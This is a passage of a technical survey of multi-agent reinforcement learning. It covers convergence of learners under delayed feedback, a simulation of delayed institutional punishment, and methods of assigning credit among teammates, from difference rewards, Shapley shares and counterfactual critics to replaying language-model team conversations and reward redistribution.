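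In *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026), the same three authors, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, study how fast the players converge in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and strategies can take any value. They leave the $d$ copies that replace missing rewards out of $n$, so their $n = 1$ is the 2025 paper's $n = d+1$. The weights below are totals, as in the 2025 paper.

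With a total weight of $d+1$, which predicts just the next round, the distance to the equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as

$$\exp(-t/d^5),$$

up to constants. With a total weight of $\tfrac{3}{2}d + 1$, which predicts about $d/2$ rounds further, it shrinks at least as fast as

$$\exp\!\big(-t/(d^2 \log d)\big).$$

Raising the delay from 10 rounds to 100 multiplies the time needed to halve the distance by 100,000 under the first formula and by about 200 under the second.

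The Matching Pennies formula suggests why. With a ten-round delay, $d - n + \tfrac{1}{2}$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for a total weight of 11 and $-5\tfrac{1}{2}$ for a total weight of 16, so the larger weight makes the inward pull eleven times stronger at the same step size. Predicting further ahead also adds error, but the error stays of the same order, so the stronger pull can outweigh it at larger step sizes. The proven step size is of order $1/(d \log d)$ instead of $1/d^2$.

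Fujimoto and colleagues then simulated Matching Pennies with delays $d$ from 2 to 80 rounds, choosing the best of 251 step sizes for each. Convergence was faster than the theorems guarantee. Convergence time grew like $d^3$ with next-round prediction and like $d$ with the longer prediction. Ten randomly generated games with five actions per player showed a similar pattern. The theorems assume an invertible payoff table, which Matching Pennies does not have, so the evidence for this game is the simulation.

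Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge a simpler way to get convergence time proportional to $d$. Each player can run $d+1$ copies of an ordinary optimistic learner that take turns, as in the single-learner method of Joulani and colleagues. Fujimoto and colleagues object that this needs more memory. The extra memory hardly matters in a small game, but it would if each strategy were a large neural network. The turns also have to line up, so that copy 1 of one player always meets copy 1 of the other.

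Players who see only the reward of the action they chose face a harder problem even without delay. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) compares them with players who see every action's reward, who can get within order $1/t$ of equilibrium after $t$ rounds. Players who see only their own reward and the opponent's action get within order $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is the best possible with this feedback. After 10,000 rounds, these distances are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

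### Games that pull players back

Matching Pennies is a borderline case. At the point $(p, q)$, the players' rewards push them in the direction $(q, -p)$, at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium. Unlike many games, it has no pull towards the equilibrium, so small timing errors determine the outcome.

Take two firms that each choose how much to produce, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and sell at a price of $1 - x_1 - x_2$. Each firm's profit is its output times the price, and at the equilibrium each produces $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the firms exceed this. Firm 1's profit changes at a rate of $-2a - b$ as it produces more, and firm 2's at a rate of $-2b - a$. Multiplying each rate by that firm's own deviation and adding gives

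$$a(-2a - b) + b(-2b - a) = -\big(a^2 + b^2 + (a+b)^2\big),$$

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. On balance the firms' incentives always point back towards it. The same sum for Matching Pennies is $pq - qp = 0$.

Zhou and colleagues define their class of well-behaved games by this test, with a positive weight for each player. They prove that plain learners converge in such games if all players have the same delays and these stay below some limit. Each player needs to see how a slight change in its action would affect its own reward, but it doesn't need to know which round each report came from.

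Delay still matters in these games. If both firms start equally far from the equilibrium and each adjusts by $s$ times the reported rate, their deviation follows $a_{t+1} = a_t - 3s\,a_{t-d}$. Without delay, the deviation shrinks to zero as long as $3s$ is below 2. With a ten-round delay, $3s$ must be below about 0.15, and above that limit the firms overshoot by more each time. Small enough steps always prevent this, unlike in Matching Pennies. Zhou and colleagues use steps that shrink over time, so the steps eventually become small enough for any fixed limit on the delay.

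In large, decentralised systems, each player may have its own delays, and these may have no upper limit. The same paper offers a variant for this case that reuses old information in rounds when nothing new arrives. This variant converges even if delays grow faster than the number of rounds played.

Convergence of this kind can be extremely slow. *On the Convergence Rates of A Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm* (Huang and Hu, 2022) bounds the rate for potential games, in which a single function measures every player's gains and losses, so players who pursue their own interests are in effect all improving the same quantity. Drivers choosing routes through a road network are the usual example. If the delay in round $t$ grows no faster than $t^\alpha$ with $\alpha < 1$, the gap to the function's best value shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{1-\alpha}$. If the delay grows in proportion to $t$,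 the guarantee weakens to $\log\log t / \log t$, and if it grows faster still, to $\log\log\log t / \log\log t$. After a million rounds these bounds are 0.001 for $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, 0.19 for linear growth and 0.37 for anything faster, so under very long delays the guaranteed gap becomes small only after far more rounds.

Both of these papers assume that players receive exact information about how changing their action would affect their reward. *Gradient-Free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards* (Héliou, Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2020) drops this assumption. Each player sees only its own reward, as an advertiser would after bidding for space. The player shifts its action slightly in a random direction, and when the reward arrives, it moves in that direction in proportion to the reward. Shifts towards better actions earn more, so on average the player moves towards better actions.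 Rewards go into a queue, and the player uses one per round, oldest first, because using a burst of late rewards all at once would disrupt its learning.

If the game has a strict inward pull, all players converge to the unique equilibrium with probability 1, as long as delays grow more slowly than $t^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Each player's regret is of order $T^{3/4} + T^{2/3 + \alpha/3}$, up to logarithms, so delays that grow more slowly than $t^{1/4}$ do not increase its order. Because players see only their own rewards, they must be able to match each reported reward to the nudge that produced it. Héliou and colleagues leave the case of unlabeled rewards as an open problem.

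Delayed payoffs can make a very large population swing back and forth between options. If drivers respond to old traffic reports, many of them move at once to a road that was empty earlier. *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (Park and Leonard, 2023) compares the standard models of how such populations learn. Some oscillate, while one well-known model stops oscillating but settles on a distorted equilibrium, in which people keep choosing worse options some of the time.

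Their remedy adds a penalty for moving far from a reference distribution of choices. This keeps the population close to the reference, so old reports remain roughly accurate. The agents then reset the reference to their current choices and repeat the process. This reaches the true equilibrium in games where, on balance, options don't become more attractive as more people choose them. These include borderline games where nothing pulls play toward the equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors between two populations.

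### Markov games with late rewards

Delays that differ between agents cause another problem in Markov games, where the state changes as the agents act. Suppose two agents visit the same state twice. Agent 1 receives feedback on the visits in order, and agent 2 receives it in reverse order. If each updates its policy as feedback arrives, they learn from the same events in different orders, and their policies gradually become unsynchronized.

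Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Delays*, solve this by having each agent hold each reward report until it has the reports on all earlier visits to that state. The agents then use rewards in the order they earned them, without communicating. In simulations this did better than using each report as soon as it arrived, and the researchers could not prove any guarantee for that simpler method.

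What the agents reach is a coarse correlated equilibrium. They follow a joint policy that may rely on a shared random signal, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own that ignores the signal. This is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, and agents can learn it without solving the much harder problem of finding one. To come within $\varepsilon$ of it, they need a number of episodes of order

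$$\frac{H^6 S\,(K + d)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $K$ the largest number of actions any agent has and $d$ the longest delay in episodes. The delay adds to the number of actions, just as it does for a single learner facing an adversary, and the number of agents does not appear.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) assume in *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback* that delays are random draws from one fixed distribution. The agents update in batches, following the same policies until enough reports have come in. Delay then adds regret only for roughly the wait at the end of each batch, and there are few batches. In their regret bound, delay contributes a separate term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, whereas the corresponding term of Zhang and colleagues grows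 with the square root of that number. The same contrast between random and adversarial conditions holds for a single learner. The term also grows with the number of agents, so the advantage shrinks in large groups. The method still works when the whole record of an episode is delayed, including the states and the other agents' actions.

These guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| Source | Kind of game | Delay | What a player sees | Outcome |
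|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* | Finite; for convergence, pairwise zero-sum | Fixed, known, shared | Every action's reward | Constant total regret; equilibrium |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum, unlimited strategies | Fixed, known, shared | Every action's reward | Equilibrium, at a proven rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Continuous, with inward pull | Shared and bounded; differing and growing for the variant | Effect of shifting its own action | Equilibrium |
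| Huang and Hu | Potential, convex | Differing, may grow | Effect of shifting its own action | Best value of the shared function |
| Héliou and colleagues | Continuous, with strict inward pull | Differing, grows slower than $t$ | Its own reward, labelled | Equilibrium, with probability 1 |
| Park and Leonard | Large populations, no outward push | Varying, bounded | Every option's payoff | Equilibrium |
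| Zhang and colleagues | Markov | Differing, bounded | States at once, its own rewards late | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Yang and colleagues | Markov | Random, from one distribution | Whole episodes, late | Coarse correlated equilibrium; Nash if two-player zero-sum |

In every row, all players follow the prescribed method. The proofs do not cover a mixture of methods or a player that tries to exploit the others' learning.

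### A simulation of delayed punishment

Delay can also affect whoever responds to the agents. In Itkin (2026), *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, an institution such as a regulator or a content moderator punishes risky behaviour using an old measurement of how common it is. The agents feel each punishment at once, but it is based on their earlier behaviour.

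Itkin first analyses a simple equation in which the share of agents behaving radically grows when the benefit exceeds the expected punishment. Near the equilibrium, a small deviation $u$ in that share follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -b\,u(t-d),$$

where $b$ measures how strongly punishment pushes the share back. The share settles if $b\,d$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, and oscillates if it is above. The two firms obey nearly the same rule, since their limit of 0.15 times a delay of 10 is 1.5. A sharper response, in which the institution switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment, raises $b$ and so reduces the delay the system can bear. Beyond the limit the swings grow to a certain size and stay there.

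The simulation tests this in a less tidy setting. It places 240 agents in a network of six communities, where each agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour in each of 500 steps. Radical behaviour pays best and draws the heaviest punishment. The chance of punishment depends on the average level of activity $d$ steps earlier. Itkin compares three kinds of agent:

- Fixed agents choose at random with probabilities that never change.
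- Reactive agents respond to the latest alarm level by a simple threshold rule and have no memory.
- Q-learning agents keep a table of 36 situations, with a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each one.

Itkin ran each combination of agent and delay 50 times, and classes a run as "runaway" if the radical share exceeds 40% at any point in its second half. The term sounds stronger than its definition, since the average share in that half never exceeded 30% in any such run.

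| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

At a delay of two steps, 90% of the reactive agents' runs were stable, but at three steps, 62% were runaway. When the alarm is low, the reactive agents all turn radical together. The institution notices only after the delay and punishes them while the alarm is high, so they all retreat and the cycle starts again. Orders in a supply chain with slow deliveries can swing in a similar way. The fixed agents avoid this cycle because they don't respond to the alarm.

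Itkin concludes that reacting to old signals causes the instability and that learning partly protects against it, because Q-learning agents carry a memory of past punishment. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. Q-learning agents also act at random 8% of the time, and Itkin notes elsewhere that such randomness damps oscillations, so memory may not be the whole explanation. Changing the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference. Even without any delay, only about 42% of the Q-learning agents' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs.

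The percentages depend on the radical share at which Itkin counts a run as runaway. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, 100% of runs are runaway with a cutoff of 30%, and 64% with a cutoff of 50%. The order of the three types stayed the same at every cutoff between these, and also in a denser network, although there 27% of the reactive agents' runs were runaway even without delay. The steps do not correspond to any real unit of time, so a delay threshold between two and three steps cannot be converted into the number of days a regulator can safely wait.

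Itkin also let the institution learn how hard to punish. With Q-learning agents and a delay of six steps, runaway runs fell from 32% to 20%, but this difference is not distinguishable from chance with 50 runs. Oscillating runs rose from 32% to 40%. The learning institution used the same delayed measurements as the one it replaced.

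## Separating one agent's effect from the effects of others

Even without delay, an agent in a team has trouble learning from its reward, because the reward depends on every agent's actions. Suppose $N$ agents share one reward. Agent 1 chooses between two actions, one of which adds 1 to the reward. Each of the other $N-1$ agents adds a random amount with variance 1, independently of the rest. The reward then has variance $N-1$ whichever action agent 1 takes.

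Agent 1 tosses a coin to choose its action in each of $M$ rounds and compares the average rewards after the two actions. Each average covers about $M/2$ rounds, so its variance is $2(N-1)/M$. The difference between the averages has twice that variance, and its standard error is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{M}}.$$

The standard error falls to half the effect when $M = 16(N-1)$, which is 144 rounds with 10 agents and 1,584 with 100. Even then, the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in 44. All the agents can toss their coins in the same rounds, so the team does not need a separate trial for each agent.

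Policy-gradient methods, which are common in training teams, face similar arithmetic. Each agent draws an action at random from its policy and then makes that action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, put the variance of agent $i$'s adjustment at approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}},$$

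where the first term comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from its teammates'. The formula builds on an analysis in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021). For a large team, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N$.

Separating one agent's effect is easier when the team's reward is the sum of individual contributions than when it depends on every agent acting correctly. If a team earns a reward only when every agent makes the right one of two choices, ten agents choosing by coin toss earn it once in 1,024 rounds on average. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent. In this game, the chance that a gradient estimate from a single sample points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.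 The variance of the estimate also falls, so low variance does not always mean that learning is easy.

### Difference rewards

Agent 1 could avoid the noise if it knew what the team would have earned in the same round had it acted differently. Difference rewards, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999, make this comparison directly:

$$D^i = r(a^i, a^{-i}) - r(c^i, a^{-i}).$$

Here $a^i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a^{-i}$ is its teammates' actions, and $c^i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. In the example, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so a single comparison gives exactly 1, however large the team. An action that raises $D^i$ also raises the team's reward, because the second term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s choice.

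The second term is the reward in a situation that did not happen, so the learner needs either a formula for the reward or a simulator that it can reset. Tumer and Agogino (2007) ran their air-traffic simulator one extra time for each agent. The designer also has to choose a sensible default action, which is not always easy.

If a simulator contains random events, the run with an agent's action and the run without it must share those events. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested this in a simulation where eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator replays each step without one agent's suppression and credits that agent with the burning it prevented. On 32 saved moments, letting the fire's random spread differ between the two runs multiplied the variance of the credit by 934. It also made 47% of the credits negative,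 although suppression in this simulation never increases burning.

### Shapley shares

Difference rewards don't sum to the team's reward when agents' contributions overlap or depend on each other. If two agents each bring enough water to put out a fire, removing either one changes nothing, so both get 0. If putting it out takes both agents, removing either one loses the whole reward, so both get the full amount. Difference rewards may also give agents no incentive to start cooperating. When a task needs three agents and only one turns up, its difference reward is 0, the same as if it had stayed away. D++, a method from 2016, addresses this by adding imagined copies of the agent and measuring how the reward changes.

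The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives agent $i$ the share

$$\phi^i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ of the other agents, and $v(S)$ is the team's reward when only the agents in $S$ act and the rest take their default actions. Agent $i$'s share is the reward it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. If either of two agents could put out the fire alone, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

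Triantafyllou and colleagues list four properties that only this rule combines. The shares add up to the total, an agent that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and agents that contribute equally get equal shares. An agent's share also depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those additions grow.

Computing exact Shapley credit requires evaluating $2^N$ groups of agents, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A learner can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which agents join, but this brings back some noise. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies Shapley credit to teams of language models. Across four benchmarks, the average score rose by 23.66% over single-agent baselines and by 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These comparisons are between whole training methods, so on their own they do not measure how much Shapley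 credit contributed.

### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to avoid both the extra simulations and the default action. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's total future reward. Write $Q(s, a)$ for the reward the team can expect if its agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow their policies afterwards. Agent $i$'s credit is

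$$A^i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b)\, Q\big(s, (b, a^{-i})\big),$$

where $\pi^i(b)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $b$. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the average value over everything the agent might have done while its teammates did what they did.

Suppose the critic values an agent's three possible actions at 10, 6 and 2, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The baseline is 7 and the credits are $+3$, $-1$ and $-5$. If the teammates had done worse and every value were five points lower, the credits would be the same.

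Subtracting the baseline does not bias learning. The baseline is the same whichever action the agent draws, and because the action probabilities always sum to one, subtracting the same amount for every action does not change the average policy update. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proves this for baselines built from rewards, and the argument holds even if the baseline comes from an inaccurate network.

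COMA uses a single critic that receives the full state and all the agents' actions, but only during training. To keep the output layer small, the network takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s actions. With eight agents and 20 actions each, it needs 20 outputs, whereas one output per joint action would require 25.6 billion.

The formula keeps the teammates' current actions fixed but not their later ones. $Q$ counts all future reward, and in later rounds the teammates respond to the agent's action. If an alternative action would have made a teammate retreat one round later, the true value of that alternative includes any reward lost because of the retreat. The credit therefore includes teammates' later reactions, as a total effect does, but leaves out any adjustment they would make in the same round.

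The critic, however, has to learn teammates' reactions from experience rather than simulate them. Its predictions may be badly wrong if the agent has rarely tried an action or its teammates have since changed their policies. A difference reward computed over a single step leaves out later reactions.

| Method | What it needs | Credit if either agent would do | Credit if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
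| Difference reward | Reward formula or resettable simulator, one extra run per agent | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share | Up to $2^N$ evaluations | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ |
| Counterfactual baseline | Central critic | 0 | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ |

The credits are what each of two agents receives when both act and together earn a reward of 1. For the baseline, I assume an exact critic and agents that each act half the time. If they acted nine times out of ten, the last figure would be 0.1, because this method gives an action less credit the more often an agent takes it.

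### Learned credit against measured credit

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues found that COMA significantly outperformed other actor-critic methods at controlling units in the video game StarCraft. Castellini and colleagues later compared methods on two tasks on a $10 \times 10$ grid, with ten runs of each. In one task, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other, predators tried to keep a moving prey in sight. COMA learned the landmark task easily with three agents but struggled with larger teams. With five or eight predators, it did worse than agents that learned independently. Exact difference rewards led to good policies at every team size. Castellini's 2022 thesis, *Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attributes COMA's poor results to the difficulty of learning its central critic.

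Moghaddasi's wildfire experiments from November 2026 test this explanation more directly by changing only the feedback. Each team has four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft on a $64 \times 64$ map, and each agent chooses among 20 combinations of moving and suppressing. The score is the burning time per cell, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of feedback and tested them on thirty new fires.

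| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Learned credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Count of treated cells on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replaying one step | 20.9% |

Difference rewards beat each alternative in all eight pairs of matched runs. They still won under two rule changes, scoring 11.3% against 21.2% for the shared reward when both applied (lower is better). Four of the eight teams with learned credit had policies stuck at extreme values, so the comparison may understate the critic's performance. However, three attempted repairs did not bring the critic's score below the shared reward's.

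Moghaddasi then replayed the fire to its end with each of an individual agent's 20 possible actions, and compared the measured effects with the credits assigned by four of the critics. The critics predicted the team's total reward well, explaining over 90% of its variation, yet their credits were 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the fire, with more replays to reduce noise, the credits were 20 to 42 times too large. In many cases all 20 actions led to identical outcomes in every replay, but the critic still assigned them different credits. It also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as it had before any training.

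A critic can predict accurately and still assign credit badly, because credit is a small difference between large numbers. For a value of 100, an error of 1% is ten times as large as a true effect of 0.1. The critic also trains only on the outcome of the action the agent took, so many different sets of values for the other 19 actions fit the data equally well. Even 256 replays per action were too noisy to establish which of an agent's actions was best, so the evidence concerns the size of the credit, not how the actions rank.

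### Rerunning a conversation

A team of language models can be rerun from an earlier point if a written record contains everything that affects the outcome, including tool results, stored memory and the choice of who acts next. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewind such a record to just before one message, generate several alternative messages, and let the rest of the team finish the task from each. An alternative's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. If four alternatives succeed in 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of their continuations, the first gets a credit of $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$.

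The teammates actually reply to each alternative, so their later reactions count without a critic having to predict them. With $k$ alternatives and $c$ continuations of each, the noise in a credit has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} \cdot \frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome. The number of agents does not appear. Chen and colleagues compared rankings from four continuations with a separate reference based on sixteen, and found a correlation of 0.69. Two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other, while a critic trained on the same data managed only 0.29.

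The signal can still disappear in a larger team. Rankings of alternative opening messages from two halves of the data correlated at 0.64 in a two-agent chain but at 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. In the longer chain, the noise variance roughly doubled, while the variance between the messages' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003 because the choice of opening message hardly affected the result.

Chen and colleagues also used the method to train a two-agent team on mathematics problems. Over five training runs, the team solved 82.8% of a 500-problem test, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every decision the same score and 69.3% for one with a central critic.

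An approach that takes less computation is to delete an agent's message and rerun the rest. This measures the value of having the agent on the team, not the value of its particular message. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a further problem in a team where several agents each examine one region of an image and another writes the report. Removing a message leaves the writing agent with an incomplete input that it would not normally receive, so the change in reward also reflects how well it handles that input.

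Deletion can still be a valid baseline within one decision. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that deletion does not bias an agent's updates if the reward without the agent doesn't depend on what the agent did. Chen and colleagues agree that it shifts the credit of every alternative message by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The shift differs between decisions, so it matters when comparing credit across agents.

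Agents in some engineering systems can be trained without replays or a critic. Yang and Liu start from a model of the whole system's desired state, such as evenly loaded servers. If an agent sends one unit of work to a server that already has three units too many, training pushes the agent away from that choice in proportion to the excess. This signal depends only on the parts of the system the agent affects, so its noise does not grow with $N$. In tests on cloud scheduling and power generation with up to 1,500 agents, training converged within ten episodes on average. The method requires that moving towards the model's target improves performance.

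### When choices share a cause

More rounds reduce noise but do not remove confounding. Suppose agent 1's action $x$ and a teammate's action $y$ are each 0 or 1, and the reward is $\beta x + \gamma y$. The difference between the average rewards after $x = 1$ and after $x = 0$ is

$$\beta + \gamma\,\big[P(y=1 \mid x=1) - P(y=1 \mid x=0)\big].$$

The bracket measures how strongly the two choices are associated. It is 1 in case B of the opening example, where both agents follow the same light, so with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$ the apparent effect in the record is $-1$. If the bracket is 0.4, the apparent effect is $+0.2$, which has the right sign but is far too small. If the bracket is above 0.5, the sign is wrong.

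Such links arise easily in a team, because agents that run the same network and observe similar things often make matching choices. Randomising agent 1's action makes the bracket zero. Policy-gradient learners already randomise to some extent. Each agent draws its action from its own policy with its own randomness, so among rounds in which it observed the same thing, its draw is independent of its teammates' simultaneous draws. This protection disappears when the policy becomes almost certain of one action, or when the learner relies on old logs that omit the reasons for the choices.

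An exact difference reward avoids this kind of confounding because the teammate's action is the same in both runs, whatever caused it. A critic that learns from the record is not protected in this way when the two agents' choices always match, as they do in case B.

An agent can also infer the hidden cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this with a single agent in environments where a hidden condition, such as the make-up of a deck of cards, affects the results. A standard learner succeeded in 60–87% of attempts, and one that was told the hidden condition succeeded in 98–99%. A learner that inferred the condition during the episode did as well as the informed one, and sometimes better. Each hint was only 55–65% accurate, but combining them over an episode identified the condition perfectly.

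An earlier method, from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020), also uses later events to separate skill from luck. It prevents the later information from revealing the agent's own action. Otherwise, the baseline could absorb the action's effect along with the luck, and a good choice would earn no credit.

### What randomising can miss

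A randomised comparison may be free of confounding and still not measure the effect of interest. Suppose ten sellers compete for ten customers, and each customer is twice as likely to choose a given seller who advertises as one who doesn't. If five randomly chosen sellers advertise, they average 1.33 customers each and the others average 0.67, so advertising seems to double sales. But if all ten advertise, each averages one customer, the same as when none do.

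One seller's advertising changes the other sellers' results, which statisticians call interference between units, so the untreated sellers do not show what would happen without advertising. The comparison is useful to a single seller deciding what to do while the others carry on as they are, but it misleads a designer who runs the same program for all ten sellers, because an update changes all of them at once. Randomising whole markets, so that either all the sellers in a market advertise or none do, would give the designer the right answer.

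Teammates' experiments distort the comparison too. If each agent in a team of ten takes a random action 10% of the time, all nine teammates follow their usual policies in only 39% of rounds. An agent may then learn to avoid a plan that would work well if its teammates were not experimenting. CLEAN, a 2014 method, has every agent play its current best action and explore by calculating what other actions would have earned, using a formula for the team's reward.

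### Tracing an effect through another agent

Randomising an action gives its total effect, but not how much of that effect passes through any one of the other agents. In the sepsis simulation described earlier, where an AI system suggests treatments and a clinician may override them, Triantafyllou and colleagues isolate the clinician's part by comparing three versions of the same case:

1. The AI suggests a different treatment, and the researchers note what the clinician does from then on.
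2. The AI suggests what it originally did, and events unfold as they originally did.
3. The AI's suggestions stay as they were, but the clinician acts as in the first version.

The change in outcome between the second and third versions is the effect that passes through the clinician alone. The researchers simulated 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of the clinician's trust in the AI. They selected 9,197 alternative actions, by either party, that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high level of trust, the effect through the clinician alone was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI's selected alternatives. Many suggestions that looked much better would therefore have worked largely by changing what the clinician did. This effect shrank as trust rose and the clinician overrode the AI less often.

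The separate effects through each agent do not necessarily add up to their combined effect. In their later study, Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. The sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their combined effect by as much as 95%. Shapley shares add up exactly to the combined effect, and they can inform judgements of blame. In the failed treatment described earlier, 26.5% of the effect of overriding the AI passed through the AI's later responses. If the clinician could not have foreseen those responses, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

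In general, even unlimited experiments cannot determine an effect that passes through one agent over several steps, because the third version combines behaviour from two histories that never occur together. The researchers therefore assume that the possible values of each action and state have a known order, and that a higher random draw never leads to a lower value. They tested this assumption in another simulation, with six agents moving through a network and 854 alternative actions. Some wrong orders caused large errors, but reversing the correct order caused relatively small ones.

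## Dividing a late team reward among steps and agents

When a team gets a single reward at the end of a long task, the learner has to divide it among both steps and agents, so the number of choices sharing the reward is the number of steps times the number of agents. Suppose that in a team of five, one agent's choice at one step adds 1 to the reward, and every other choice adds a random amount with variance 1. If the team were rewarded after every step, the noise would come from four other choices, and by the same arithmetic as for a single round, 64 trials would bring the standard error down to half the effect. If the reward comes only after 100 steps, the noise comes from 499 other choices, and the same precision takes 7,984 episodes.

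### Turning one reward into many

Reward redistribution replaces the final reward with many small ones, one for each agent at each step, which add up to the original. An ordinary learning method then trains on the small rewards. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, make the split in two stages. Agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ is

$$r^i_t = w^i_t\, u_t\, R,$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $u_t$ is the share that belongs to step $t$, and $w^i_t$ is agent $i$'s part of that share. The step shares sum to 1 over the episode, and the agent shares sum to 1 within each step. With two agents, three steps and a final reward of 10, the split might look like this:

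| Step | Step's share | Agents' shares | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Total | 1 | | 5.3 | 4.7 |

After the episode ends, a neural network takes as input what each agent observed and did, and predicts each agent's share of the reward at each step. One set of layers relates each step to the steps before it. Another relates the agents to one another and approximates Shapley shares by sampling groups of agents. The network also takes the last observations and actions as input, so its predictions can depend on how the episode turned out. Otherwise, two episodes that look alike until the last moment would get the same credit even if only one ended in a goal.

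Training adjusts the network's predictions so that they sum to the actual final reward. It also teaches the network to predict each agent's action from its internal representation, which encourages that representation to encode what each agent did. The learner then rescales the predictions into positive shares of that reward.

The first training target constrains only the total reward. Suppose every win needs a pass at step 10 and a shot at step 12. A network can predict the total perfectly by assigning the whole reward to the shot or by splitting it evenly between the two. Because its input includes the end of the episode, it could get the total right without learning anything about the pass. Whether the split reflects real contributions depends on the design of the layers and on how varied the episodes are.

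### Does the best policy stay the same?

Extra rewards can distract agents from the real goal. If a football program earns a small reward for every pass, it may learn to pass the ball back and forth and never shoot. Potential-based shaping is a standard way to avoid this. The designer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, such as how close the ball is to the goal, and pays the agent the change in score at each step. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards sum to

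$$\big[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so moving the ball forward and back again earns nothing. If all final states have the same score, the total depends only on where the episode started. Every policy then gains the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

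Kapoor and colleagues argue that their rewards have the form required by the shaping theorem. They define agent $i$'s score at step $t$ as the reward allotted to it up to that step. But this score depends on the whole episode, including the final reward, whereas the theorem requires a score that depends only on the state. Agent $i$'s rewards also sum to its share of the final reward, which its own behaviour affects, rather than to a constant.

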